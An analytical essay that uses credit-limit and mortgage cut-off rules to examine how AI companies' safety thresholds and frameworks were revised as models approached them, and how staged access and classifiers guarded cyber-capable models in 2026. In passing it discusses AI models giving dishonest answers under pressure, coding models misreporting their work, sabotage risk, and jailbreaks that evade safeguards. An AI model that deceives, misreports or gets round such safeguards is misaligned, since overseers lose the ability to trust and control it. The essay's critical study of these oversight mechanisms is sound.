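Lenders applied performance thresholds to people long before anyone wrote them for AI systems. A credit card limit is permission to borrow up to a set amount, and a customer who handles a small limit well often gets a bigger one. In the United States, software makes most of these decisions without the customer asking. Credit therefore provides a long record of how automatic rules work at scale, including in recessions, when lenders want to cut limits.

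### One card account

A credit card lender starts with an applicant's credit score. FICO, the most widely used American score, ranks people by how likely they are to have trouble with a debt, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. It uses their credit history but not their income or assets. The lender picks a cut-off, issues cards to applicants who meet it, and sets their first credit limits.

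People with poor credit scores start with a low limit that tends to rise over time, a pattern lenders call "low and grow". *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2025) covers cards from large US banks between 2014 and 2024. Customers scoring below 600 started with an average limit of $700, which rose to $2,700 after five years and almost $5,000 after eight. Those scoring above 760 started at more than $12,000 and had about $15,000 after five years.

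Some of that growth comes from failed accounts dropping out of the average. Among low-score cards that survived to 2024, the average limit rose from $1,300 to $2,300 in five years, an increase of 75 percent rather than 285 percent.

Banks rarely publish the rule that decides who gets an increase. Aydin (2022), in *Consumption Response to Credit Expansions*, gives a simplified version of the one used by a large bank in Turkey. The bank's software periodically goes through all existing cardholders and raises a customer's limit if:

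1. the bank expects to gain from the increase, after allowing for the risk of default;
2. the bank's own risk scores for the customer are good enough;
3. credit records show no past delinquency, meaning late or missed payments;
4. enough months have passed since the last increase;
5. enough months have passed since the customer opened the card;
6. the customer has agreed in writing to automatic increases;
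7. the current limit is less than four times the customer's stated income.

These credit limit increases are a form of automatic advance, although staff often adjust the thresholds. The waiting periods between increases let the bank see how a customer handles one limit before it grants the next. They also slow down borrowers who repay small debts only to get a higher limit and then default on it.

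### Who gets an increase

The Turkish bank's rule requires both good repayment and an expected profit. American data suggest that profit matters in the US too. *More Credit, More Debt* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026) reports that about 12 percent of US cards get a higher limit each year, which adds about $160 billion of available credit. Banks initiate around 80 percent of these increases. They approve only about one in three customer requests for an increase, according to *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), a report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator.

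Most credit card profit comes from customers who carry debt from month to month and so pay interest. Almost 4 percent of them get an unrequested credit limit increase each quarter, compared with 2 percent of customers who always pay in full. When customers ask for an increase, the two groups get one equally often.

Full payers may need extra credit less often, or already have high limits. But Bord and colleagues also compared similar cards, controlling for the current limit, credit score and income. Customers who carried debt worth 30 to 70 percent of their limit were the most likely to get an increase, an effect about as large as that of a credit score 60 points higher. Customers with more debt were less likely to get one, presumably because they were more likely to default.

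So the test for a limit increase is closer to "profitable and unlikely to default" than to "repays well". Many card companies run large experiments to find the most profitable rule for changing limits, which Bord and colleagues compare to reinforcement learning. They also found that banks that mention AI or machine learning more often in their annual filings rely more on limit increases to support customers' debts, though counting words in a filing is a crude measure of AI use.

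### What a higher limit does to the borrower

Many customers who don't need more credit still borrow more when their limit rises. *Do Liquidity Constraints and Interest Rates Matter for Consumer Behavior?* (Gross and Souleles, 2001), a study of thousands of US card accounts, found that debt rose by 10 to 14 percent of the increase in the limit. The response was largest among people close to their old limit, but even those well below it borrowed more.

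Banks choose whom to give more credit, which makes such results hard to interpret. If a bank raises limits for people who are about to borrow more anyway, the higher limit will appear to cause the debt. Aydin avoided this problem by randomising. The Turkish bank had approved 45,307 customers for an automatic increase, and for nine months from September 2014 it withheld the increase from 12,683 of them, chosen at random. The average increase was $1,600, or 145 percent of average monthly income.

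Participants borrowed and spent 11 cents for each extra dollar of limit in the first quarter, and 28 cents by the third year. Customers far from their limit and those with savings also borrowed more. Aydin found no link at this bank between higher limits and later income, which weakens one possible explanation, that customers took the increase as a sign that their income would grow. Nearly all participants had received increases before, so they had had a chance to learn that higher limits weren't linked to later income.

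The American figures are similar. Bord and colleagues found that customers used a smaller share of their limit just after an increase, but returned to the old share within about six months. By then, their debt had grown by about 30 percent of the increase.

A customer's clean record on a $700 limit is therefore weak evidence that they can repay the larger debt they will probably run up on a $2,700 limit.

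### Who has to agree

More credit can help borrowers get through a bad month, but it can also leave them with more debt than they would have chosen. Several governments don't let banks decide alone whether to extend more credit, and Bord and colleagues summarise their rules.

| Place | Can a bank raise a limit without being asked? |
|---|---|
| United States | Yes, if the customer can reasonably afford the payments |
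| United Kingdom | Yes, except for customers in persistent debt for 12 months or more |
| Australia | No, and the bank may not suggest an increase either |
| Canada | Only if the customer consents to each increase; Singapore and New Zealand have similar rules |
| European Union | Only with the customer's approval; member states had until 20 November 2026 to apply this |

In Britain, customers count as being in persistent debt if they pay more in interest and fees than they repay of the amount borrowed. The American affordability rule seems to have little effect. The CFPB cites research that found it did not change banks' decisions.

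Many customers of the Turkish bank had given general written consent to automatic increases, so the bank could raise their limits repeatedly without asking again, whereas Canada's rule requires a new decision from the customer each time.

Bord and colleagues used a model of household borrowing to estimate what such rules would do in the United States. A ban like Britain's made people better off by the equivalent of a 1.1 percent rise in consumption. People who struggle to resist spending gained a lot, and everyone else lost a little from having less credit. A consent rule did about as well only if people understood their own weakness, because those who didn't would accept increases that harmed them. These results depend on how common self-control problems are, which Bord and colleagues inferred from borrowing patterns.

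### The dispute over 620

A cut-off also affects the people who apply it. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, told lenders how to use FICO scores. In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac asked for a basic review of applicants above 660, a comprehensive review between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. A score of 620 was not a minimum. Fannie Mae had no minimum score until 2008, and after that it still allowed exceptions for some loans that staff reviewed by hand.

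Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, studied more than a million US home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's finances, those just above the credit score cut-off of 620 were 10 to 25 percent more likely to default within two years than those just below it. This was despite the fact that someone who scores 621 is almost the same risk as someone who scores 619, and if anything slightly safer. The average default rate was 5 percent, so the gap was roughly half to one percentage point.

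Keys and colleagues attributed this to securitisation, in which lenders sell loans that others bundle into securities for investors. They argued that investors preferred loans to borrowers who scored above 620, and that a lender expecting to sell a loan had less reason to interview the borrower or question a claimed income, because someone else would bear the loss. For comparison, they looked at well-documented loans, which left less for the lender to find out. These loans had a similar cut-off at 600, and twice as many were sold just above it as just below, but there was no significant difference in defaults.

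Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, gave a simpler explanation, that lenders checked less above 620 because they were following the guidelines. Suppose that a careful check costs $2 for every $100 lent and catches 40 percent of applicants who would default, and that a defaulter repays nothing. If a share *q* of applicants would default, checking saves an average of $100 × 0.4 × *q* for every $100 lent. This exceeds the $2 cost only if *q* is above 5 percent, so a sensible lender checks only applicants whose risk of default is higher than that.

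Suppose there are 100 applicants on each side of this cut-off, and about five in each group would default. On the side where the lender checks applicants, it rejects two of the five and makes 98 loans, of which three default (3.1 percent). On the other side, it makes all 100 loans and five default (5 percent). The default rate therefore jumps at the cut-off even if the lender keeps every loan.

The two explanations differ on whether lenders sold a larger share of their loans above 620. Keys and colleagues couldn't show this directly because their main data covered only loans lenders had sold. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans lenders had kept, and found that the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620 and 660, but the share sold did not.

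Keys and colleagues replied that this result mixed two separate markets, one for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one for loans sold to private buyers. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18 percent of the loans in one of their main samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. The screening cut-offs also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down. Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger argument. Their evidence shows that the jump at 620 can't prove that selling loans made lenders careless, but it doesn't rule out that it did.

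Both sides agree that lenders looked less closely at applicants who had met the cut-off score. Any threshold that also reduces scrutiny can have this effect, including those that would move Utah's AI prescribing program from reviewing every prescription to reviewing only a sample.

### When the scores stop meaning the same thing

In the example above, a statistical model fitted to the checked loans would predict a default rate of 3.1 percent for this group. If the lender later stopped checking, the actual rate would rise to 5 percent. The model's prediction would be too low even though every applicant's score was accurate.

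Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argue in *The failure of models that predict failure* that, as securitisation grew before the financial crisis, American mortgage lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even if other information suggested trouble. Lenders also increasingly set interest rates by what investors could see. The 2009 version of the paper reports that credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 3 percent of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006.

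Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. It predicted too few defaults, and the errors grew as securitisation spread. They were largest for borrowers with low scores, little documentation or large loans relative to the home's value, the people a lender most needs to ask about. When the researchers tested a model on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation had grown so much, the errors averaged about zero.

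Falling house prices explain part of the failure. After Rajan and colleagues allowed for them and refitted the model over time, about half the error remained. Their data covered only securitised loans, so they couldn't check whether the same models failed for loans that lenders kept. But their argument relies on changes over time rather than on the jump at 620, so Bubb and Kaufman's objection doesn't refute it.

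The rating agencies had similar trouble. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent. For years before that, investors had been buying securities based on the old predictions.

### How limits come down

Credit card lenders can raise or lower a customer's limit, and in the United States they don't need the customer's consent for either. Bord and colleagues report that in a typical quarter, about 4 percent of active cards get an increase and 0.5 percent get a cut.

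Card companies cut credit limits more often in bad times, as the CFPB's *New report explores the impact of credit card line decreases on consumers* finds they did in the Great Recession and at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Many people also lost whole accounts in the Great Recession. PYMNTS, a payments news site, cites New York Federal Reserve figures in which open card accounts fell from around 500 million in mid-2008 to 378 million in the third quarter of 2010. Some of that drop came from customers closing accounts themselves or being unable to open new ones.

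In 2020, lenders mostly stopped granting limit increases. The second quarter was the only one between 2014 and 2024 in which cuts exceeded increases, though cuts still affected few cards even after doubling. Reg Report's *Bureau review shows credit card limits declined during pandemic* (2021) reports that people with high scores saw the largest declines in their limits. Because these people have the largest limits, the pattern makes sense if banks were worried about how much customers could suddenly borrow, rather than trying to punish bad borrowers.

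The CFPB's figures on who suffers a cut, drawn from a sample of about five million credit records, also suggest that lenders respond to more than missed payments:

- Cuts were four times as common among people with a recent delinquency on a credit card.
- About 67 percent of the people whose limits fell had no such delinquency.
- The median cut removed about 75 percent of the credit on the card.

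The first two findings are compatible because most people pay on time. If one cardholder in nine had recently fallen behind, both findings would be exactly true. Some of the people without a card delinquency may have missed payments on other loans or shown other signs of trouble. Others may have behaved as before while their bank became more cautious, and credit reports don't show which reason applied.

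A cut can also make a reliable customer look riskier. Someone who owes $940 on a card with a $4,000 limit is using 23.5 percent of it. If the bank cuts the limit to $1,000, they are using 94 percent without spending another dollar. Credit scores tend to fall when people use more of their limit, and a lower score can give other lenders a reason to offer less credit.

This effect seems to be modest for most people. Around the time of a cut, median scores fell by 1 to 12 points among customers without a recent card delinquency, compared with 33 to 87 points among those with one. American Banker's *Card issuers resisted slashing credit limits during pandemic* reports a CFPB estimate that a severe cut could lower a score by 9 points. People with good scores could often turn to other cards to replace the lost credit, but card balances among those with poor scores were still depressed three quarters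 after the cut.

Limit cuts give lenders a workable way to reduce permission, because a lender loses money if it leaves a limit too high and can lower it without waiting for a regulator. Cuts are much less reliable as a judgement of the borrower. Banks lower limits when their own risk rises, which is often when customers most need to borrow, and a customer who has met every obligation can still lose most of their limit.

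### Whether credit is a ratchet

Card limits are mostly not a ratchet when judged by the four signs. Missed payments make a cut much more likely, so failure does reduce permission. Limits can also fall faster than they rise, since a bank can remove three quarters of a limit at once but may wait months between increases. US law does make limits slightly more like a ratchet, because a bank must give a reason for cutting a limit or refusing a request but not for an unrequested increase.

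Total credit limits rose from $3.6 trillion in 2014 to $5.7 trillion in 2024, with one small dip in 2020. This is weak evidence that individual limits only go up, because inflation accounts for much of the recent growth. The CFPB also reports that cuts have become more frequent since late 2022 for customers with middling or poor scores.

Mortgage lenders could approve riskier loans without lowering the 620 credit-score cut-off. If Rajan and colleagues are right, lenders did less of the checking that had made a given score reassuring, so the same cut-off came to allow more risk. A regulator who watched only for changes to the cut-off would have missed this.

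Outside lending, many insurers in the United States use credit records to help set premiums, landlords use them to choose tenants, and some employers look at applicants' credit reports. Before Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recommended cut-offs, they studied how FICO scores related to mortgage defaults and found that borrowers with scores of 620 or below accounted for about half of the defaults. That kind of evidence doesn't show whether someone will crash a car, damage a flat or do a job badly.

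## What happened to the AI thresholds when models came near them

AI companies change the text of their thresholds, whereas mortgage lenders kept the same credit-score cut-off of 620 for years while its meaning changed. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have also rewritten their frameworks. Many of the changes fixed early mistakes. A change suggests a ratchet if the company made it when a model was close to the threshold and the new wording allows that model to be deployed.

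### Anthropic's first changes

Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help crossed a threshold that automatically required stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a checkpoint, which leads only to more testing and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had decided that the abilities it first chose didn't justify the stronger safeguards.

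The same revision relaxed two testing rules that Anthropic had just failed to meet in full. Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline and had not designed its tests in one area to show the required sixfold safety margin. The new version allowed six months between rounds of testing and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said the short deadline had led to rushed work and its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. These reasons are believable, and a company trying to hide a weakening of its rules would be unlikely to have published its own lapses. The revision also added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development.

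The timing of a change in May 2025 looks worse. That month, Anthropic activated ASL-3, the third of the AI Safety Levels into which it grouped its safeguards. ASL-3 includes security against people who might steal a model's weights, and its older text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

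Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said this is more likely to follow a jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards, than a theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rest on anything Anthropic had newly learned. The company had already reviewed in October 2024 which attackers the standard covered, and it excluded these insiders only in the month when it had to meet the standard.

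### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund read this as implying a pause if the measures weren't ready. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, removed that language. It also moved a stronger security standard, designed to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

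The rewrite merged two thresholds for AI research into one. A model would have crossed the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would then have had to explain how it had reduced to an acceptable level the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite removed this threshold, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

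This matches the second sign of a ratchet more clearly than anything else in Anthropic's record. A model that could replace a junior researcher without doubling the pace of AI progress would no longer cross any research threshold. However, Anthropic had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement. Version 3.0 then introduced regular Risk Reports. Anthropic therefore kept much of the analysis, but it no longer had to show that it had made the risk acceptable.

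The research threshold kept changing after the merger.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: doing all the work of an entry-level researcher. Upper level: dramatically speeding up the growth of effective computing power |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, but explicitly referring to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
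| 3.4, July 2026 | Doubling the pace of progress compared with both the expected pace without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much |

In its April clarification, Anthropic chose the more demanding reading, because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. The July version ruled out another way to cross the threshold. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year, and would now improve by 6 without AI's help but 12 with it. AI has doubled the current pace, but that pace is only 1.2 times the old one, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic excludes such cases because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and AI that merely offsets a slowdown is weak evidence of that.

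In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, making it harder to reach in one way and easier in another. A model now has to substitute for scarce experts instead of just helping a team significantly. But the threshold now covers weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, while version 3.0 of the policy required damage far beyond that.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

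The evaluator METR had doubted Anthropic's assessments of this threshold for months. In May, METR (2026) found that the February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a survey whose sample size and questions made it weak evidence.

The public version of Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's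 Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but says that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with 80 percent of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. That range was too wide for anyone to say with confidence whether Anthropic was above or below 2. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted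 most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

In early November, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's work that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet it. Both statements can be true, because the threshold counts progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

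The finding required surprisingly little. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- run ambitious research projects on security;
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems;
- assess its models' alignment systematically;
- improve its own attempts to break its safeguards;
- publish Risk Reports on this work, with outside review.

Many of these plans come from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company doesn't treat as hard commitments. Protecting model weights from state-level attackers remains a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic must delay development in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. One is when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon build a comparable model.

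The policy firmly requires outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold only through its expectations and overall pace, it may not yet have such a model. This gap may make little practical difference because METR is already reviewing Anthropic's reports, but a company less willing to admit reviewers could use it to avoid review.

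Anthropic's 2025 policy would probably have required much more. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, recalls a general understanding that the old upper research level would require protection against state-backed attackers. He thought Anthropic could achieve this within two years only by pausing development or slowing it about as much. Anthropic met a threshold that might have triggered a pause less than nine months after it removed the implied pause from its policy.

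### Limits that depend on competitors

A company can also loosen its requirements without rewriting its framework, if the framework already allows this in response to a rival. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic broadened its clause allowing this. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it applied whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts with weaker requirements and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

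OpenAI still has an escape clause like Anthropic's 2024 one. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts at misuse, while those on a rival's equally dangerous model stop only 60 percent. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 70 percent if it announced the change and judged that the change added little to overall risk, since attackers would probably use the rival's model anyway. Other companies with similar clauses could make the same argument, and most of the industry could end up with safeguards nearly as weak as those of its least careful company.

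Stelling, Murray and colleagues point to this danger in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised in 2026). Google DeepMind's third framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a harmful scenario possible. The paper also cites the Frontier Model Forum's counterargument that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI's clause at least sets its conditions in advance and requires an announcement, which makes it easier to monitor than a rewrite. In August 2026, OpenAI responded to Astra's cyber ability by pausing some of its work rather than lowering its requirements.

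### xAI's honesty limit, and two disputed releases

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which, as Stelling and colleagues note, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. The sequence matches the second sign of a ratchet closely, although a draft is a weaker promise than a finished policy.

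The August framework did include one clear numerical limit. xAI would not deploy a model that gave dishonest answers more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure to lie. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that gave dishonest answers 71.9 percent of the time, and that xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

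This argument has some merit, because a test of honesty in conversation may not predict how a model writes software. But programming models often act with little supervision, and one that misreports its own work could do considerable damage. If MASK was the wrong test, xAI could have set a different limit for coding models before the release. Instead, it interpreted its rule in a way that allowed a model well over the limit.

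xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but also describes it as just below the threshold, which makes sense only if it is the share of dishonest answers. A result this close to the limit says little about which side the model is really on. If the test had 1,000 independent questions, a model with a true rate of 51 percent would score 49 percent or lower about 11 percent of the time. The limit is also very lenient, since a model can meet it while lying in nearly half of the cases.

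Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog The Midas Project, gives two further examples from February 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, a level that requires safeguards against harmful actions nobody asked the model to take. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet this standard, but called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure that ability, so on this reading the safeguards would depend on a condition the company couldn't reliably test.

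Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. An updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the older model's evaluations still applied, then said that its further tests had confirmed the mode was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, but the dates alone don't prove it.

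### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and assigning responsibility for decisions. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent and gave lower scores for discretionary wording such as "may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, a second scored the last, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

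Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, xAI 16, and Cohere the lowest at 8. The median was 18 percent. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 51 percent, so scores were low partly because companies had not adopted commitments their peers had already made. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept.

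Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues lowered some of their scores as a result.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test safeguards | No commitment to outside testing of safeguards |
| xAI | Will notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Research threshold gives an example: twice the 2020–2024 pace | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
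| Google DeepMind | Two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Google DeepMind | Will update safety cases after new tests and threat analysis | May update them if it considers this necessary |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils involved in oversight | "Appropriate governance function" |

Removing the number from a research threshold makes it harder to dispute a company's claim to be below it. METR could dispute Anthropic's claim to be below a factor of 2 because Anthropic had committed to that factor, but nobody could make the same calculation for "substantially" faster progress at Google DeepMind.

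These scores measure only what companies write, so a company could strengthen its internal checks, publish less about them, and score lower. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for version 2.2 of its policy, written before the company dropped the implied pause. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining that change at length, but found no clear justification for the revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind.

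### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's defenders first point out that version 3.0 left existing protections in place. The company still commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, and it promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. The promises it weakened were about future models.

Anthropic (2026) also argues that it wrote those promises with too little knowledge. In 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces, and the company left its higher safety levels largely undefined. When models approached a threshold, the tests often couldn't settle whether they had crossed it. Models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful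 models are available by the time they finish. According to the research organisation RAND, the strongest security standard, which would protect against the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

Karnofsky adds that thresholds distort judgement when crossing them would force a long pause, because everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed them. He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions because of it. He also expects that a pause by Anthropic alone would make the company look alarmist and help competitors raise money and recruit staff.

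Critics argue that a commitment was never real if the company revises it when it becomes inconvenient. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to change the policy, including its key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but he concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise.

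California law requires companies to follow their published safety frameworks, but this is of little help to critics. Anthropic complies through a separate document, which it released shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher says this document attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to prefer it on balance. They reason that Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They consider the last option the most honest, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they think Anthropic could have made more promises within its own control, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval for the most capable models.

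Events since then give each side some support. Once crossing the research threshold no longer risked a pause, Anthropic declared that it had crossed it, which fits Karnofsky's argument. Critics can reply that the company made the declaration only when doing so had few consequences. The August report also weakens Karnofsky's case, because Anthropic publicly said it was below a factor of 2 when its private estimate was close to 2, even though the consequences of crossing were already less severe.

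The defence explains why Anthropic couldn't keep its most demanding promises, but it is much less convincing about the lower research threshold. That threshold required Anthropic to make a written case that the risks were acceptable, and Anthropic was already writing reports on the same subject.

A notice period would help show whether a company loosened a threshold to correct a mistake or to clear a model that was about to cross it. If the looser threshold applied only to models that began training after its publication, the company could correct the mistake without also clearing that model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect.

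## Staged access to the strongest AI models in 2026

A company can decide for each release who may use a model and for what, without rewording its safety framework. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used staged access for their strongest models, giving them to small groups first and larger ones later. Their main worry was cyberattacks, because a model that finds software flaws is as useful for exploiting them as for repairing them.

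| Date | Model | Who could use it from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 partners |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 200 partners |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5; Claude Mythos 5 | Everyone; existing Mythos partners |
| 12 June | Both | No customers |
| 26 June | Claude Mythos 5 | A small group of US organisations |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers |
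| 1 July | Claude Fable 5 | Everyone |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Everyone |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved security researchers |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Everyone, with advanced cyber work limited to a few testers |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Members of OpenAI's programme for defenders |

### Project Glasswing

In early April, Anthropic let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company said broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards.

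On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic picked organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The evidence for expanding access was that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. This shows that the model was useful to defenders but doesn't show that access was safe. The announcement included no figures on misuse or leaks.

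General release would need highly robust safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop" them.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. It said in the launch announcement that it had been improving its safeguards over the past few months and that they were now robust enough for general release. It later added that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams.

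Anthropic's statements of 2 and 9 June are hard to reconcile as written. On 2 June, it said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it launched were deliberately imprecise, and it said they were stricter than would be ideal. That may explain the difference, though Anthropic didn't give this explanation. Outsiders couldn't check whether the safeguards were strong enough, because the company had never said how strong they needed to be.

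Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier detects one, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user is told. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, and at launch only existing Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would keep the cybersecurity safeguards but remove the biology and chemistry ones.

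The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and most of those sessions were probably harmless. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifiers flagged 5 percent of all sessions, they would flag 500 sessions to catch the malicious one. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should get answers only to requests that were blocked as a precaution, not to the dangerous ones.

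Anthropic offered several pieces of evidence that the safeguards worked:

- The classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, in tests where nobody tried to evade them.
- One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message cyber requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.
- Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and didn't find one.
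- The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

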